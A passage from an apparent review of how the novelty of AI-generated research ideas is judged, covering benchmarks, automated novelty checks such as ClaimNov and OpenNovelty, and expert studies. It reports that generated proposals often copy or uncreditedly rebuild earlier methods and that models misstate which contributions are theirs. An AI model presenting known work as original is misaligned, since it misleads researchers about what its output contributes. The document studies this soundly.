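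The models' written reasons were much better than their scores. GPT-5's reasons covered about 90% of the reviewers' points about what was already known, and few of its arguments lacked support in the material provided. The models could apparently list the overlaps but not decide how much they mattered. Liu and Zhai (2026), in *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*, describe NovBench, another 2026 benchmark, as a test of the quality of written novelty assessments. The RINoBench results suggest that a model could do well on such a test and still reach the wrong verdict.

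RINoBench also leaves out an important kind of case, submissions whose authors had missed the work that reviewers held against them. The benchmark's related works are the ones that each paper cited, and Schopf and Färber removed ideas whose reviewers relied on other papers. This ensures that a judge has the material it needs.

### What reviewers' labels measure

Novelty labels taken from peer reviews repeat the reviewers' mistakes. In one case where retrieval supposedly misled GPT-5.4, the paper being judged was about "hallucination snowballing", where one AI agent misreads an image and other agents build on the error. GPT-5.4 withdrew its verdict of "novel" after the search found a 2024 paper on hallucination snowballing in vision-language models. The reviewers had praised the new setting. They may have known about the earlier paper and still considered the new setting a real advance. If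 they didn't know about it, GPT-5.4 was arguably right and the label wrong.

The labels may also measure overall quality. Liu and Zhai took the ICLR papers from 2022 and 2023 with the highest and lowest novelty ratings and scored them with several automated systems. Only RAG-Novelty, a judge that reads a paper along with information about its nearest neighbours, agreed well with the reviewers. Its correlation with their ratings of technical novelty was 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement. The correlation was still 0.68 when Liu and Zhai gave the judge a random other paper's neighbour information instead, so it can hardly have been comparing the paper with prior work. The correlation disappeared among accepted papers, so RAG-Novelty had mostly been recognising good papers.

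The human-only set from Sternlicht and colleagues has the same problem. Its novel ideas all come from highly rated accepted papers, and its less novel ones all come from poorly rated rejected papers. A judge could do well on it by recognising good papers, so even 84% may overstate how well it judges novelty.

They respond to doubts about the labels by arguing that the instability does not depend on the labels. If a judge prefers different ideas in the same pair under two prompts, at least one verdict is wrong, whichever idea is more novel. This is convincing, except that both verdicts could be right if the reviewers were wrong, because the reviewer prompt is about what reviewers thought and the plain prompt is about what is novel. But the reviewers would have to be wrong about half the pairs to explain GPT-5.4's results, and the professor's 30 verdicts make that very unlikely. The argument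 does not cover the comparisons of accuracy, because the rankings of judges and checkers, and the finding that retrieval helps little, do depend on the labels.

HindSight, a 2026 evaluation by Bo Jiang, scores generated ideas against later papers and their impact instead of relying on reviewers. This replaces opinion with observable evidence, but it doesn't measure novelty. An idea that repeats a standard technique could still score well, because later papers will keep using that technique.

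### Changing the prior work

Liu and Zhai found a way to test novelty scores without any labels. Let *s*(*P*, *C*) be the score that a system gives to a paper *P* when *C* is the pool of prior work. The true novelty of *P* may be unknown, but some changes to the pool should have a predictable effect:

- Redundancy: the score should fall when the pool comes to contain more of the paper. In the simplest case, *s*(*P*, *C* with a copy of *P* added) < *s*(*P*, *C*).
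- Relevance: the score should rise when papers from a distant field replace the pool.
- Time: the score should fall as the pool moves to later years, because later papers absorb more of what *P* contributed.

These tests covered 100 papers on each of ten research topics. The table shows how often the score moved in the right direction, counting no movement as a failure. The AI Scientist's check ran on only three topics and used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. The "nearest paper" score is the embedding distance to the closest paper in the pool and involves no judge.

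| Change to the pool | AI Scientist | RAG-Novelty | AutoResearchClaw | Nearest paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add an exact copy | 70% | 28% | 100% | 100% |
| Add a paraphrase | 73% | 26% | 60% | 99% |
| Add a quarter of the paper's claims, spread over other papers | 50% | 24% | 2% | 66% |
| Replace the pool with a distant field | 89% | 29% | 3% | 100% |
| Use later papers instead of the latest earlier ones | 40% | 17% | 2% | 42% |

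In 30% of cases, the AI Scientist's score for a paper did not fall when the pool contained an exact copy of it. RAG-Novelty's score usually did not change, which fits the earlier evidence that it does not use the retrieved papers. The tournament in Si and colleagues' pipeline produces rankings, so it needed a different test. Adding a copy of a paper to the tournament lowered that paper's rank about as much as adding an unrelated paper did.

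OpenNovelty, which writes an assessment and cites evidence for it, did far better in a separate test on two topics. It correctly identified every exact copy, 96% to 100% of the paraphrases, and 76% to 78% of the claims spread over several papers. It raised no false alarms on 99 papers whose pools contained nothing planted. So language models can compare a paper with prior work quite well, at least when they have to identify the specific paper that contains a claim.

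A good novelty score must pass these tests, but passing them is not sufficient. The tests check only the direction in which a score changes, use pools of one or two thousand papers, and cannot remove the effect of what a model memorized in training.

### Distance is not novelty

Since judges are so unstable, it is tempting to do without them. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling AI Scientists to Recognize Innovation*, propose Relative Neighbor Density, which needs only embeddings and arithmetic. The idea behind it is that a new idea should lie in a sparser region of the literature than the papers around it. For any text with embedding *v*, let *v*₁, …, *v*_Q be the *Q* nearest papers and *d* the cosine distance, which is small when two embeddings point in nearly the same direction. The neighbour density is

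ND(*v*) = (*d*(*v*, *v*₁) + … + *d*(*v*, *v*_Q)) / *Q*

The name is slightly confusing, because this is an average distance, so a high value means a sparse region. The method computes it for the idea and for each of its *P* nearest papers. The novelty score is the percentage of those papers whose value is no higher than the idea's:

score = 100 × (number of the *P* papers with ND ≤ ND(idea)) / *P*

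Wang and colleagues use *P* = 100 and *Q* = 50. As a smaller example, suppose the idea has a value of 0.30 and its five nearest papers have values of 0.20, 0.25, 0.28, 0.35 and 0.40. Three of the five are no higher than 0.30, so the score is 60. In a more crowded field where every distance is half as large, the score would still be 60. This is the method's main advantage, because a plain average distance would make everything in the more crowded field look less novel.

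Each method's score is the chance that it rates a novel paper above one that is not novel, so 50% is no better than guessing. When the novel papers came from medicine and the others from machine learning, Relative Neighbor Density scored 79.5%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with ten related papers scored 59.7%, and a plain average distance scored 36.2%.

The test set makes these figures hard to interpret. The "novel" papers were recent ones from a leading conference and a leading journal, while the "not novel" papers were older and heavily cited. Those older papers were often very novel when they appeared, and they lie in crowded regions because so many researchers followed them. The test therefore shows that the score can distinguish recent papers from famous older ones, but not that it can recognise a known method in a new proposal.

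One earlier paper is enough to refute a claim of novelty, but the score depends on the average distance to 50 papers. If an obscure paper contains exactly the proposed idea, at distance 0, and the other 49 are each 0.40 away, the average is 0.392, barely below the 0.40 it would be if all 50 were 0.40 away. In Liu and Zhai's tests, adding an exact copy lowered the score 99% of the time, but a drop of any size counted. Putting all of a paper's claims into one earlier paper should make the paper look less novel than spreading them over several, but the score fell further in only 7% of cases.

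A question can be farther from earlier papers than another and still be less novel. In RQ-Bench, the authors' questions were closer to the background papers than the generated ones were, on both embedding models that Sinhahajari and colleagues tried, but the experts found the authors' questions less obvious. A vague question can be far from every paper because it contains little that is specific to any of them, while a good question may share much of its vocabulary with the work it builds on.

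Embeddings are more useful for finding candidate papers than for scoring novelty. Liu and Zhai collected 197 cases in which an ICLR reviewer had disputed a paper's novelty by naming an earlier paper. Adding the earlier paper to the comparison pool changed the nearest-paper score in only 25% of cases, because some other paper was usually closer. But the named paper had a median rank of eighth among the neighbours, so a short list would often include it. Somebody still has to read the list and recognise which paper contains the idea.

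## Checking a proposal claim by claim, and the cost of false alarms

A false alarm, the rejection of an idea that is new, is easy to overlook because usually nobody sees the idea again. Gupta and Pruthi's experiment included no new ideas, so a program that rejected everything would have had a perfect score. In October 2026, Liu and colleagues tested seven existing novelty checks on both new and known ideas. They also built ClaimNov, a check that splits a proposal into separate contribution claims before judging it.

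### The known ideas and the new ones

Each check received a proposal (a title and a description of 150 to 400 words) and a pool of earlier papers with their abstracts. Checks that normally search the literature searched this pool instead. Every check that needed a language model used Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose training data ends in January 2026.

The known ideas came from 95 papers that the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning had singled out as spotlights. All had first appeared online after March 2026, so the model could not have seen them in training. Sonnet 4.6 disguised each paper as a new proposal at four levels:

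1. It changed "we did" to "we propose" and left the content much as it was.
2. It paraphrased everything in different vocabulary.
3. It gave the work a new motivation, reordered the contributions and left the method unnamed.
4. It started from a different theoretical or practical problem, replaced numbers with general statements and emphasised secondary points.

This gave 380 disguised copies, and each check judged every copy twice. In one run, the pool contained the source and up to 19 related older papers, so the check should have rejected the copy. In the other run, the source was missing and nothing else in the pool contained the proposal, so the check should have passed it.

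For the new ideas, Liu and colleagues had Sonnet 4.6 write 100 follow-up ideas for each of 30 papers presented at a machine-learning conference in 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 listed each idea's contributions and compared them with the eight nearest earlier papers and the eight nearest papers published after March 2026. An idea qualified if the later papers contained at least one of its contributions and the earlier papers contained none. The researchers selected 400 of the 407 qualifying ideas and called them "later-realized".

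Later publication is decent evidence that an idea was worth having, but weaker evidence that it was new, because one contribution is enough to qualify and checking eight abstracts can easily miss earlier work.

### Catching copies and rejecting everything else

| Check | Copies rejected, of 380 | Rejected with the source removed, of 380 | Later-realized ideas rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| First AI Scientist | 380 | 91 | 51.8% |
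| Si and colleagues' filter | 380 | 359 | 96.0% |
| ResearchAgent | 338 | 260 | 98.5% |
| AI Scientist-v2 | 362 | 117 | 39.2% |
| Chain-of-Ideas | 368 | 31 | 3.8% |
| AutoResearchClaw | 85 | 0 | 0% |
| ScholarEval | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| ClaimNov | 367 | 18 | 1.5% |

The researchers had to add rules for three of the rows, because ResearchAgent and ScholarEval (a tool that scores an idea against a set of papers) give scores without a pass mark, and the AI Scientist-v2 gives no verdict. With the best possible cut-off, ScholarEval would have caught 359 copies and rejected 29.5% of the later-realized ideas. AutoResearchClaw's keyword comparison caught 85 of the 95 copies at the first level of disguise and none at the other three.

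The AI Scientist's check rejected all 380 copied proposals, but it named the source for only 292 of them, even though it could list up to three papers. It also rejected about a quarter of the proposals when the source was missing, so its rejection rate alone overstates how well it detects copying.

If a check rejects a share *f* of new ideas, a generator whose ideas are all new needs 1/(1 − *f*) attempts on average to get one through. That is about two attempts for the AI Scientist's check and 25 for the filter from Si and colleagues' pipeline. Generating an idea takes little work compared with running the experiments, so needing two attempts may be acceptable if the check catches more known ideas. It would be less acceptable if the check tended to reject the better ideas, which the test does not measure.

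Chain-of-Ideas caught nearly all the copies with few false alarms. Its prompt, printed in *Chain of Ideas* (2024), tells the model to flag an idea only if the idea and an existing paper "can be considered identical". This strict standard probably explains why it rejected so few new ideas.

ClaimNov's lead over Chain-of-Ideas is less solid than it looks in the table. One starting paper accounts for 14 of Chain-of-Ideas' 15 false alarms, and one accounts for four of ClaimNov's six. GPT-5 relabelled the later-realized ideas and confirmed 305 of them as new. On those, Chain-of-Ideas had no false alarms, while ClaimNov rejected 1.3%. Liu and colleagues describe the two as statistically level on whole proposals. ClaimNov's final model call costs about one cent, compared with four for Chain-of-Ideas, but its earlier steps cost money too. In a small pilot with larger pools, ClaimNov's full check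 cost about nine cents per idea and Chain-of-Ideas about five.

### From 1% to 96%

The result for Si and colleagues' filter is surprising because, in the original pipeline, this filter and a feasibility filter together removed only about 1% of proposals.

The 2026 test used a different judge, different candidate papers and a different search from the original. The original judge was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024. The original candidates came from keyword searches of Semantic Scholar, which may return only loosely related papers. In the 2026 test, the pool for a later-realized idea typically held about 174 papers that cited the starting paper or were cited by it. The model had written the idea from that starting paper, so much of the pool was close to the idea by construction. The search also ranked the pool by embedding similarity, which brings the closest papers to the top.

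The number of comparisons cannot explain the change because it went down, from ten papers per idea to five. If each of *m* comparisons independently has a probability *q* of finding a match, and one match is enough for rejection, the idea fails with probability

1 − (1 − *q*)^*m*

With five comparisons, a 96% rejection rate requires *q* to be about 47%. With ten comparisons and a 1% rejection rate, *q* is only 0.1%. Real comparisons are not independent, so these figures only roughly indicate how much the results of individual comparisons must have differed between the two cases.

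Sonnet 4.6 seems to have treated nearly any closely related paper as the same problem with the same approach. The runs without the source support this, because the filter still found a supposed match for 359 of 380 proposals in pools of at most 19 papers. When the true source was in the pool, the filter named it in 379 cases. Running the 2024 judge on the new pools would show how much of the change is due to the model and how much to the papers. Until then, neither 1% nor 96% can be attributed to the filter alone.

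### How ClaimNov works

ClaimNov has five stages:

1. GPT-4o mini extracts one to four contribution claims from the proposal and labels each as a problem, a method, a resource (such as a dataset) or a result. It does the same for the abstracts in the pool.
2. For each claim, the program retrieves the most similar claims of the same type, at most one per paper. It takes ten in a small pool and about 35 in a larger one.
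3. GPT-4o mini rates how far each retrieved claim covers the proposal's claim, from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (fully covered).
4. The program combines the ratings into a coverage value for each claim and a novelty score for the proposal.
5. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads the resulting profile, which lists the claims, their closest matches, the ratings and the abstracts of up to eight papers. It decides whether one of those papers already does substantially what the proposal describes. If so, it names the paper and the claims that the paper covers.

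In the fourth stage, a rating ℓ becomes *e* = (ℓ − 1)/4, which runs from 0 to 1. The program sorts the values for a claim *c* from highest to lowest and gives each one half the weight of the one before. The coverage of the claim is

*a*(*c*) = (*e*₁ + *e*₂/2 + *e*₃/4 + …) / (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …)

Both sums have as many terms as there are matches. The proposal's novelty score is then

*N* = 1 − (sum of *w* · *a*(*c*) over all claims) / (sum of *w* over all claims)

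where the weight *w* is 0.4 for a problem, 0.3 for a result, 0.2 for a method and 0.1 for a resource.

Suppose a proposal applies a standard technique to an unusual problem, and each claim has three matches. The method claim has ratings of 5, 3 and 2, which become 1, 0.5 and 0.25. Its coverage is (1 + 0.25 + 0.0625)/1.75 = 0.75. The problem claim has ratings of 2, 2 and 1, so its coverage is (0.25 + 0.125 + 0)/1.75 = 0.21. The score is

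1 − (0.2 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.21)/(0.2 + 0.4) = 0.61

so the proposal looks fairly new even though one paper fully covers its method. If the method were unusual and the problem familiar, with the ratings swapped, the score would be only 0.43. Liu and colleagues chose the weights to reflect what counts as a contribution in AI research, and users can change them. As they stand, they are generous to a known method under a new problem, which is how a standard technique often appears.

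Averaging over the matches can also understate how fully prior work covers a claim. If one paper fully covers the claim and nine others are unrelated, the coverage is only about 0.50, although the one paper is enough to refute the claim.

For these reasons it matters that the verdict comes from the judge in the last stage, not from the score. One heavily disguised copy described a way to keep a model stable as it learns by trial and error. With its source in the pool, the copy scored 0.52, which suggests that about half of it was new. The judge rejected it because one paper strongly covered three of its four claims. With the source removed, the copy passed. The researchers found that the score ranks claims reasonably well, but that no threshold separates known proposals from new ones well.

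It is less clear how the judge would treat the standard technique in the example above. Under its prompt, the judge checks whether a paper has both the same core problem and the same core approach, which would let the proposal through. But under the same prompt, an idea is not novel if its core contribution is known, even if its side claims are new. The verdict would depend on whether the judge considered the technique the core of the proposal or a tool for studying the problem.

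Liu and colleagues also tested versions with one stage changed. When the judge read the eight nearest abstracts instead of the profile, it rejected 11.8% of the later-realized ideas. A stricter rule rejected a proposal if any single paper established its central claim. This caught all 380 copies, but it also rejected 56.8% of the later-realized ideas and 197 proposals whose source was missing. Most research builds on something known, so such a rule rejects much ordinary good work.

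The profile helped some judges less than others. With gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, it reduced false alarms from 25 to 1 out of 400, but the number of copies caught also fell, from 319 to 287 out of 347. The profile mainly made this model flag less often, rather than more accurately.

### Known ideas that nobody had disguised

ClaimNov was much worse at catching already known ideas among the 3,000 generated ones than at catching the copies. Opus 4.6 had matched 837 of the generated ideas to an earlier paper that seemed to do the same thing. Liu and colleagues report results for 407 of these, of which ClaimNov rejected 72, or 18%. The version that reads abstracts without the profile rejected 55%. The comparison slightly favors that version, since Opus had picked out the matches from the same abstracts.

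Some of the matches were also wrong. Annotators checked 15 of them by hand and judged only nine to be known. If that proportion holds, about 244 of the 407 ideas were known, and ClaimNov's 72 rejections caught at most 30% of them, compared with 97% of the disguised copies. A disguised copy keeps every main claim of one paper, while a known idea that a model produces by itself may match the paper less closely.

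The annotators also examined 45 of the later-realized ideas, comparing each with the 20 most similar earlier papers. They confirmed 28 as new and found the other 17 already known. After weighting for how they had chosen the sample, the researchers estimate that about 60% of the 400 were new. Some of the "false alarms" in the main test were therefore correct rejections. The hand-checked ideas allow a cleaner comparison:

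| Check | Rejected, of 28 confirmed as new | Rejected, of 17 already known |
|---|---|---|
| First AI Scientist | 11 | 11 |
| Si and colleagues' filter | 24 | 17 |
| Chain-of-Ideas | 0 | 2 |
| ClaimNov | 2 | 0 |

These numbers should not be read as error rates, because the counts are small, one person judged each idea, and 20 of the 45 ideas were in the sample because an automated check or labeller had objected to them. Even so, the pattern is hard to dismiss. The two checks with low false-alarm rates let through nearly all the known ideas, and the two that stopped more known ideas also rejected many new ones. None of the four separated known ideas from new ones well, although two of them had looked nearly perfect on the copies.

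### What the supplied papers made easy

Giving every checker the same papers is a sensible way to test comparison on its own. Shahid and colleagues had done this on a smaller scale in 2025, when they ran the prompts from the AI Scientist, Si and colleagues, and their own checker on 32 ideas, giving every prompt the same ten papers for each idea. They report about 13% higher agreement with experts for their own checker, but it had an advantage because its prompt contained examples labelled by the same experts.

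But such a test provides very little evidence about retrieval. When Liu and colleagues tried an ordinary keyword ranking on 347 copies in the 2026 test, it put the source first in the 20-paper pool every time. The disguises had changed the sentences but evidently kept enough technical vocabulary to identify the source among so few papers. In the experiment with a real index and models from 2024, by contrast, finding the source was the weaker step.

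When the researchers expanded the pools for 40 of the source papers to about 200 papers each, ClaimNov's catches at the hardest level of disguise fell from 35 to 28 out of 40. Chain-of-Ideas caught 35 in the larger pools, but it rejected eight proposals when the source was missing, compared with one for ClaimNov. Both would probably do worse in a real search, which runs over millions of papers.

Sonnet 4.6 also wrote the copies and the new ideas that it judged. Models can favour their own writing, and it is unclear which way this would push the results. The runs with other judges reduce the concern somewhat, although Sonnet still wrote all the proposals. The test also covers only English-language AI research. In mathematics, where a paper's main result is often a single theorem, a weight of 0.4 for the problem would make little sense.

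### Comparing contributions with full texts

ClaimNov knows the earlier literature only through abstracts, which seldom mention standard techniques. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *OpenNovelty*, describe a system that reads whole papers. It is meant to help reviewers of finished manuscripts, and it works as follows:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 extracts the paper's main task and one to three contributions. It writes six to twelve search queries, including variants in other terminology.
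2. The WisPaper search engine returns hundreds or thousands of results. Filters reduce them to 60 to 80 papers and remove any that appeared after the manuscript. In one example, 2,328 results became 73.
3. For each contribution, the model compares the full text of the manuscript with up to ten of these papers, one at a time. It answers "can refute", "cannot refute" or "unclear".
4. The program assembles the answers into a report, with no further model calls.

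To answer "can refute", the model must quote the relevant passages from both papers. The program then searches the papers for the quotations and changes the answer to "cannot refute" if it can't find them. This keeps invented quotations from counting as evidence, but a genuine quotation may not support the verdict, so somebody has to read it.

Full texts should help the system recognize standard techniques, but it cannot reliably interpret formulas, and it ignores figures and pseudocode. It probably could not have identified Tai's Model as the trapezoidal rule from the equations alone.

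OpenNovelty is deliberately designed to err towards missing known work rather than wrongly flagging new work, because Zhang and colleagues think a wrong accusation harms authors more than a missed overlap does. That is reasonable for peer review. One might well choose the opposite balance for an AI research system at the idea stage, since it has no reputation to damage and a missed overlap can waste a full set of experiments. Zhang and colleagues also note that "cannot refute" means only that the system found no conflicting paper.

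By January 2026 they had published reports on more than 500 conference submissions, but they leave measuring the system's accuracy to future work. The system did well in Liu and Zhai's tests with planted copies, which provide some independent evidence of its accuracy but cover only two topics.

The October 2026 comparison included a simplified version of the design that used keyword search and abstracts instead of WisPaper and full texts. It rejected a proposal only if earlier papers refuted every contribution. It caught 379 of the 380 copies, rejected 38 when the source was missing, and rejected 11.5% of the later-realized ideas. Rejecting proposals for a single refuted contribution raised the false-alarm rate to 55.8%, close to the result of ClaimNov's stricter rule.

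### One known part in a new proposal

Many proposals contain one known contribution among several new ones. Ideally, a check would pass such a proposal and identify the earlier paper. Liu and colleagues tested for this with two further sets of proposals.

The 160 proposals were based on ICLR submissions from 2022 and 2023. For each submission, a reviewer had said that a specific earlier paper already contained one of the contributions. The conference nevertheless accepted 62 of the submissions. ClaimNov rejected 3% of those 62, Chain-of-Ideas 10%, the AI Scientist's check 53% and Si and colleagues' filter 81%.

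ClaimNov was worse at naming the earlier paper. It ranked the reviewer's paper first in 21% of the 160 cases, while choosing the paper whose embedding was closest to the whole proposal succeeded in 37%. Part of the problem was that ClaimNov cannot look for prior work on a claim it has failed to extract, and when the disputed contribution was a resource, it extracted a claim of that type in only 12 of 39 cases. The labels are also rough. Annotators examined 100 such disputes and judged by majority vote that only 40 had both a genuine objection to novelty and the right earlier paper.

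The other set has cleaner labels. Sonnet 4.6 took 100 of the later-realized ideas and worked the main contribution of one earlier paper into each. These are the results, out of 100:

| Check | Passed the proposal | Named the added paper | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First AI Scientist | 18 | 23 | 0 |
| Si and colleagues' filter | 0 | 63 | 0 |
| Chain-of-Ideas | 76 | 11 | 0 |
| OpenNovelty-style check | 83 | 68 | 64 |
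| ClaimNov | 91 | 25 | 18 |

The first three checks name a paper only when they reject a proposal. ClaimNov could name one while accepting a proposal, but it seldom did. The simplified OpenNovelty design was far better at the task you would want a claim-by-claim check for.

A plain keyword search ranked the added paper first in 74 cases, partly because the proposals described its contribution explicitly. Combining that ranking with ClaimNov's verdict would have passed the proposal and named the paper in 67 cases. ClaimNov's main strength is therefore deciding which proposals to pass, and a simpler search can name the paper.

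### Correcting the claim instead of rejecting the proposal

Naming the right paper does not ensure that the proposal will credit it. In *RINI*, Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models from the Qwen, GLM and Kimi families an earlier paper that contained the central method and asked them for research proposals. Of the 175 proposals that annotators read, 137 acknowledged that the paper was relevant, but only 61 correctly credited it with the method.

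In 71 other proposals, the model presented a different feature as the contribution, but in 37 of them the same paper also contained that feature. So a proposal can falsely claim novelty even when retrieval has found the relevant paper and the model has identified the connection.

Du and colleagues built a tool, also called RINI, that edits such proposals. It links each claim of ownership to a passage in the earlier paper, checks whether any remaining difference holds up when compared with that paper, and makes at most four local changes. On the 240 proposals that needed correction, revision without the earlier paper succeeded in 11.7% of cases, direct revision with the paper in 39.1%, and RINI in 72.2%. Across all 360 proposals, RINI left the research question intact in all but one.

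In the experiment behind these figures, the tool receives the right paper and a statement that the paper establishes the contribution. The experiment therefore does not test the harder steps of finding the paper and recognising the overlap. One annotator judged each revision. When two reviewers re-examined 30 proposals from the full set, they agreed that 24 of RINI's versions and 19 of the direct revisions needed no further correction, a smaller gap than in the figures above.

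One proposal introduced a "Token-Level Max-Sum" search method, which compares each word of a query with every word of a passage, keeps the best match for each query word and adds up the scores. ColBERT, an established search method, scores passages the same way. RINI's edits credited ColBERT and turned the claimed advantages into questions to test in the experiment, but left the method and evaluation plan unchanged. Rejecting the proposal as unoriginal would have been justified for the method, but it would also have discarded an experiment that may be worth running.

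## What expert reviewers find and what they miss

RINI can correct a proposal only after somebody supplies the right earlier paper. Search tools often miss that paper, so finding it tends to fall to people who know the field. How well they do this seems to depend heavily on their instructions. Two studies showed experts similar generated proposals but left very different impressions of how original the proposals were.

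### Rating ideas blind

For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto recruited 49 researchers in 2024, and each wrote one idea for a project on prompting language models. For each human idea, an AI pipeline running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated and selected one on the same topic. A third set contained 49 generated ideas that one of the people running the study had picked by hand, 17 of which the pipeline had also selected.

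A language model then rewrote all the ideas in one style and format. In a small test, experts who tried to tell the human ideas from the generated ones did no better than chance. A group of 79 reviewers, some of whom had also written ideas, scored the ideas from 1 to 10 without knowing where they came from. These are the averages over their 298 reviews:

| Ideas | Novelty | Excitement | Feasibility |
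|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.84 | 4.55 | 6.61 |
| Generated, chosen by the pipeline | 5.64 | 5.19 | 6.34 |
| Generated, chosen by a researcher | 5.81 | 5.46 | 6.44 |

The difference in novelty was modest but statistically significant, and remained significant when the researchers averaged the scores by idea or by reviewer. Individual novelty scores had a standard deviation of about 1.8, so with a gap of 0.8, many human ideas still scored higher than many generated ones. The human ideas were also not the writers' best. Of the 49 writers, 37 came up with their idea for the study, and on average they ranked it in the top 43% of their past ideas.

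In 80 of the 298 reviews, the reviewers linked to existing papers to explain why an idea was not novel. A detection rate can't be calculated from this figure because nobody knows how many of the ideas were not novel. The reviewers spent an average of 32 minutes on each review, which leaves little time to search for earlier work.

The reviewers also agreed rather poorly with each other. The researchers randomly split them into two halves and tested whether the halves agreed on which ideas belonged in the top and bottom quarters. Agreement was 56.1%, where guessing would give 50%. On the same measure, reviewers of language-model papers for a 2024 conference reached 71.9%. The averages in the table are therefore more trustworthy than the reviewers' judgment of any one idea.

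### Looking for the source

Gupta and Pruthi told 13 experts to start from the opposite assumption, that the work was plagiarized, and to search for the source. The experts examined 50 documents. Two experts assessed four proposals from the 2024 study and ten papers that the AI Scientist's developers had showcased. The other 36 documents were new proposals from a cheaper run of the 2024 study's pipeline, on topics the experts had named as their own areas. For each topic, an expert chose three of five proposals to assess.

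The experts scored each document from 1 to 5. For every document with a 4 or 5, Gupta and Pruthi wrote to the authors of the supposed source and adjusted the score if the authors disagreed. The table gives the final scores:

| Score | Meaning | Documents | Of these, source authors replied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | The method maps one-to-one onto one or two earlier papers | 9 | 7 |
| 4 | A significant part of the method mixes two or three earlier works | 9 | 5 |
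| 3 | Decent similarity, but no exact match with a few papers | 16 | 4 |
| 2 | Very slight resemblance | 14 | 2 |
| 1 | Completely original | 2 | 0 |

The headline figure of 24% covers the 12 documents that kept a score of 4 or 5 after the authors replied. Seven were direct copies (14%) and five borrowed substantially (10%). Adding the six cases in which Gupta and Pruthi could not reach the authors gives 36%.

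The right-hand column also shows how often the experts scored documents too high. Gupta and Pruthi contacted authors only about documents that had started with a 4 or 5, so the authors must have marked down the six in that column that ended with a 3 or 2. The experts had therefore originally flagged 24 of the 50 documents. Authors replied about 18 of them, and a third of those accusations were not upheld. In four cases the score fell by two points or more.

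If the six unanswered cases were confirmed at the same rate, four more would be real, for a total of 16 of 50, or 32%, so the 36% is probably a little high. The sample is also small. With 12 of 50 confirmed, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 14% to 37%.

Gupta and Pruthi acknowledge that their instructions invite confirmation bias, since an expert looking for a copy may want to find one. Writing to the source authors was a good safeguard because they know their own method best, but the claim they received named their own paper, and they might enjoy the credit. Nobody rechecked the documents that initially scored 3 or less, so the procedure could remove false accusations but not add sources that experts had missed. Gupta and Pruthi think the true rate is higher than theirs because their experts had limited time. But letting experts choose three of five proposals may have favoured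 those whose source they already recognised.

A score of 4 is also debatable, since a combination of known parts can be new. Failing to credit the parts is a fault even if the combination is new, but a reader who only wants to know whether the method already existed should probably start from the 14%.

The showcased documents did no better than the fresh ones. Of the four proposals that the 2024 study's researchers drew at random, one received a 5 and one a 4. Of the AI Scientist's ten papers, two received a 5 and one a 4. In total, five of the 14 showcased documents were confirmed cases, compared with seven of the 36 fresh ones.

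### Whether both results can be right

Generated ideas could be more original on average and still include many copies. The size of the problem is easy to estimate. Suppose the reviewers in 2024 scored copies like any other generated idea, at 5.64 on average, and that a copy deserves a 1. If 14% of the generated ideas were direct copies, their corrected average would be

0.86 × 5.64 + 0.14 × 1 = 4.99

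which is barely above the human average of 4.84. If 24% were copies, it would be 4.53, and the human ideas would be ahead.

However, the human ideas may need the same correction. If 14% of them were copies too, their average would drop to 4.30, and most of the gap would return. The 2024 reviewers found familiar methods among the human ideas. One reviewer wrote that an idea differed from "program-of-thought", an existing method in which the model writes code to solve a problem, only by a step that decides whether to use code. An expert looking for copies might well have given that idea a 4.

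Gupta and Pruthi included no human proposals, so their study cannot show that language models copy more than people do. An experiment to test this would mix human and generated proposals, hide their origin, and ask half of the experts to rate novelty and the other half to look for a source. It would measure both the effect of the instructions and the difference between people and models. Until someone runs it, the higher novelty ratings are weak evidence of originality, because the reviewers who gave them missed at least one direct copy.

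### What happened when people carried out the ideas

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, the planned follow-up to the 2024 study, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned 43 researchers to carry out 24 of the AI-generated ideas and 19 of the human ones. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each and wrote a short paper. Then 58 reviewers assessed the papers and code without knowing whether the ideas came from an AI or a person.

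| Average novelty score | Before execution | After execution |
|---|---|---|
| Generated ideas | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Human ideas | 4.91 | 4.90 |

The generated ideas lost 1.05 points and the human ideas lost 0.01. The difference between these losses is statistically significant, but the human ideas' small final lead is not.

The fall in novelty scores is odd because participants could alter details such as datasets and baselines but not the method, so its relation to earlier work stayed the same. Any new publications that made the ideas look older in the meantime should have affected both groups. Regression to the mean is also an unlikely explanation, because the researchers assigned ideas at random instead of selecting the highest-rated ones.

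A likelier explanation is that reviewers' novelty ratings reflect their other impressions of the work. Reviewers of the proposals often assumed that the experiments would succeed, while reviewers of the finished papers could see the results. One reviewer complained that a method called "Empathetic Cascading Networks" did little better than a basic prompt asking for empathy. The paper and code may also have made familiar methods easier to recognise. Si and colleagues grouped comments on novelty with those on motivation, so their analysis doesn't separate these explanations.

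Their main text does not respond to the finding of plagiarism, and the experiment could not have settled the matter, because a copied method may still score well. Several participants later turned their projects into paper submissions. The study's rules required them to disclose whether the idea came from a person or a model, but this would not point readers to an uncredited source.

### Inspecting finished papers

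Experts have also examined the output of systems that run their own experiments. *CodeScientist* (2025) describes a system that combines ideas from papers with reusable blocks of code. The system produced 19 potential discoveries. Outside reviewers assessed them as they would conference papers, and the developers reviewed the code. After both reviews, six met minimum standards of soundness and incremental novelty. The 13 failures do not show how often the system rediscovered known results, because a result could also fail for being unsound. But since only about a third passed, a system's own count of discoveries can overstate what it found.

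Passing peer review is weaker evidence of novelty than it sounds. The AI Scientist manuscript passed the first round of review at a workshop in 2025, but the reviewers were judging a submission, not searching for its source. In the 2024 study, the "Semantic Resonance" proposal copied a published method, yet reviewers gave it an average overall score of 6, compared with 4.85 for all the pipeline's ideas.

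Questions from unpublished research offer a stricter test because the people who worked on them know the area thoroughly. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished papers, and the original authors graded the results. The agents handled the engineering, but their papers had far fewer references than the originals (36 against 69 in one case and 16 against 52 in the other), although a short reference list doesn't prove that they missed a source.

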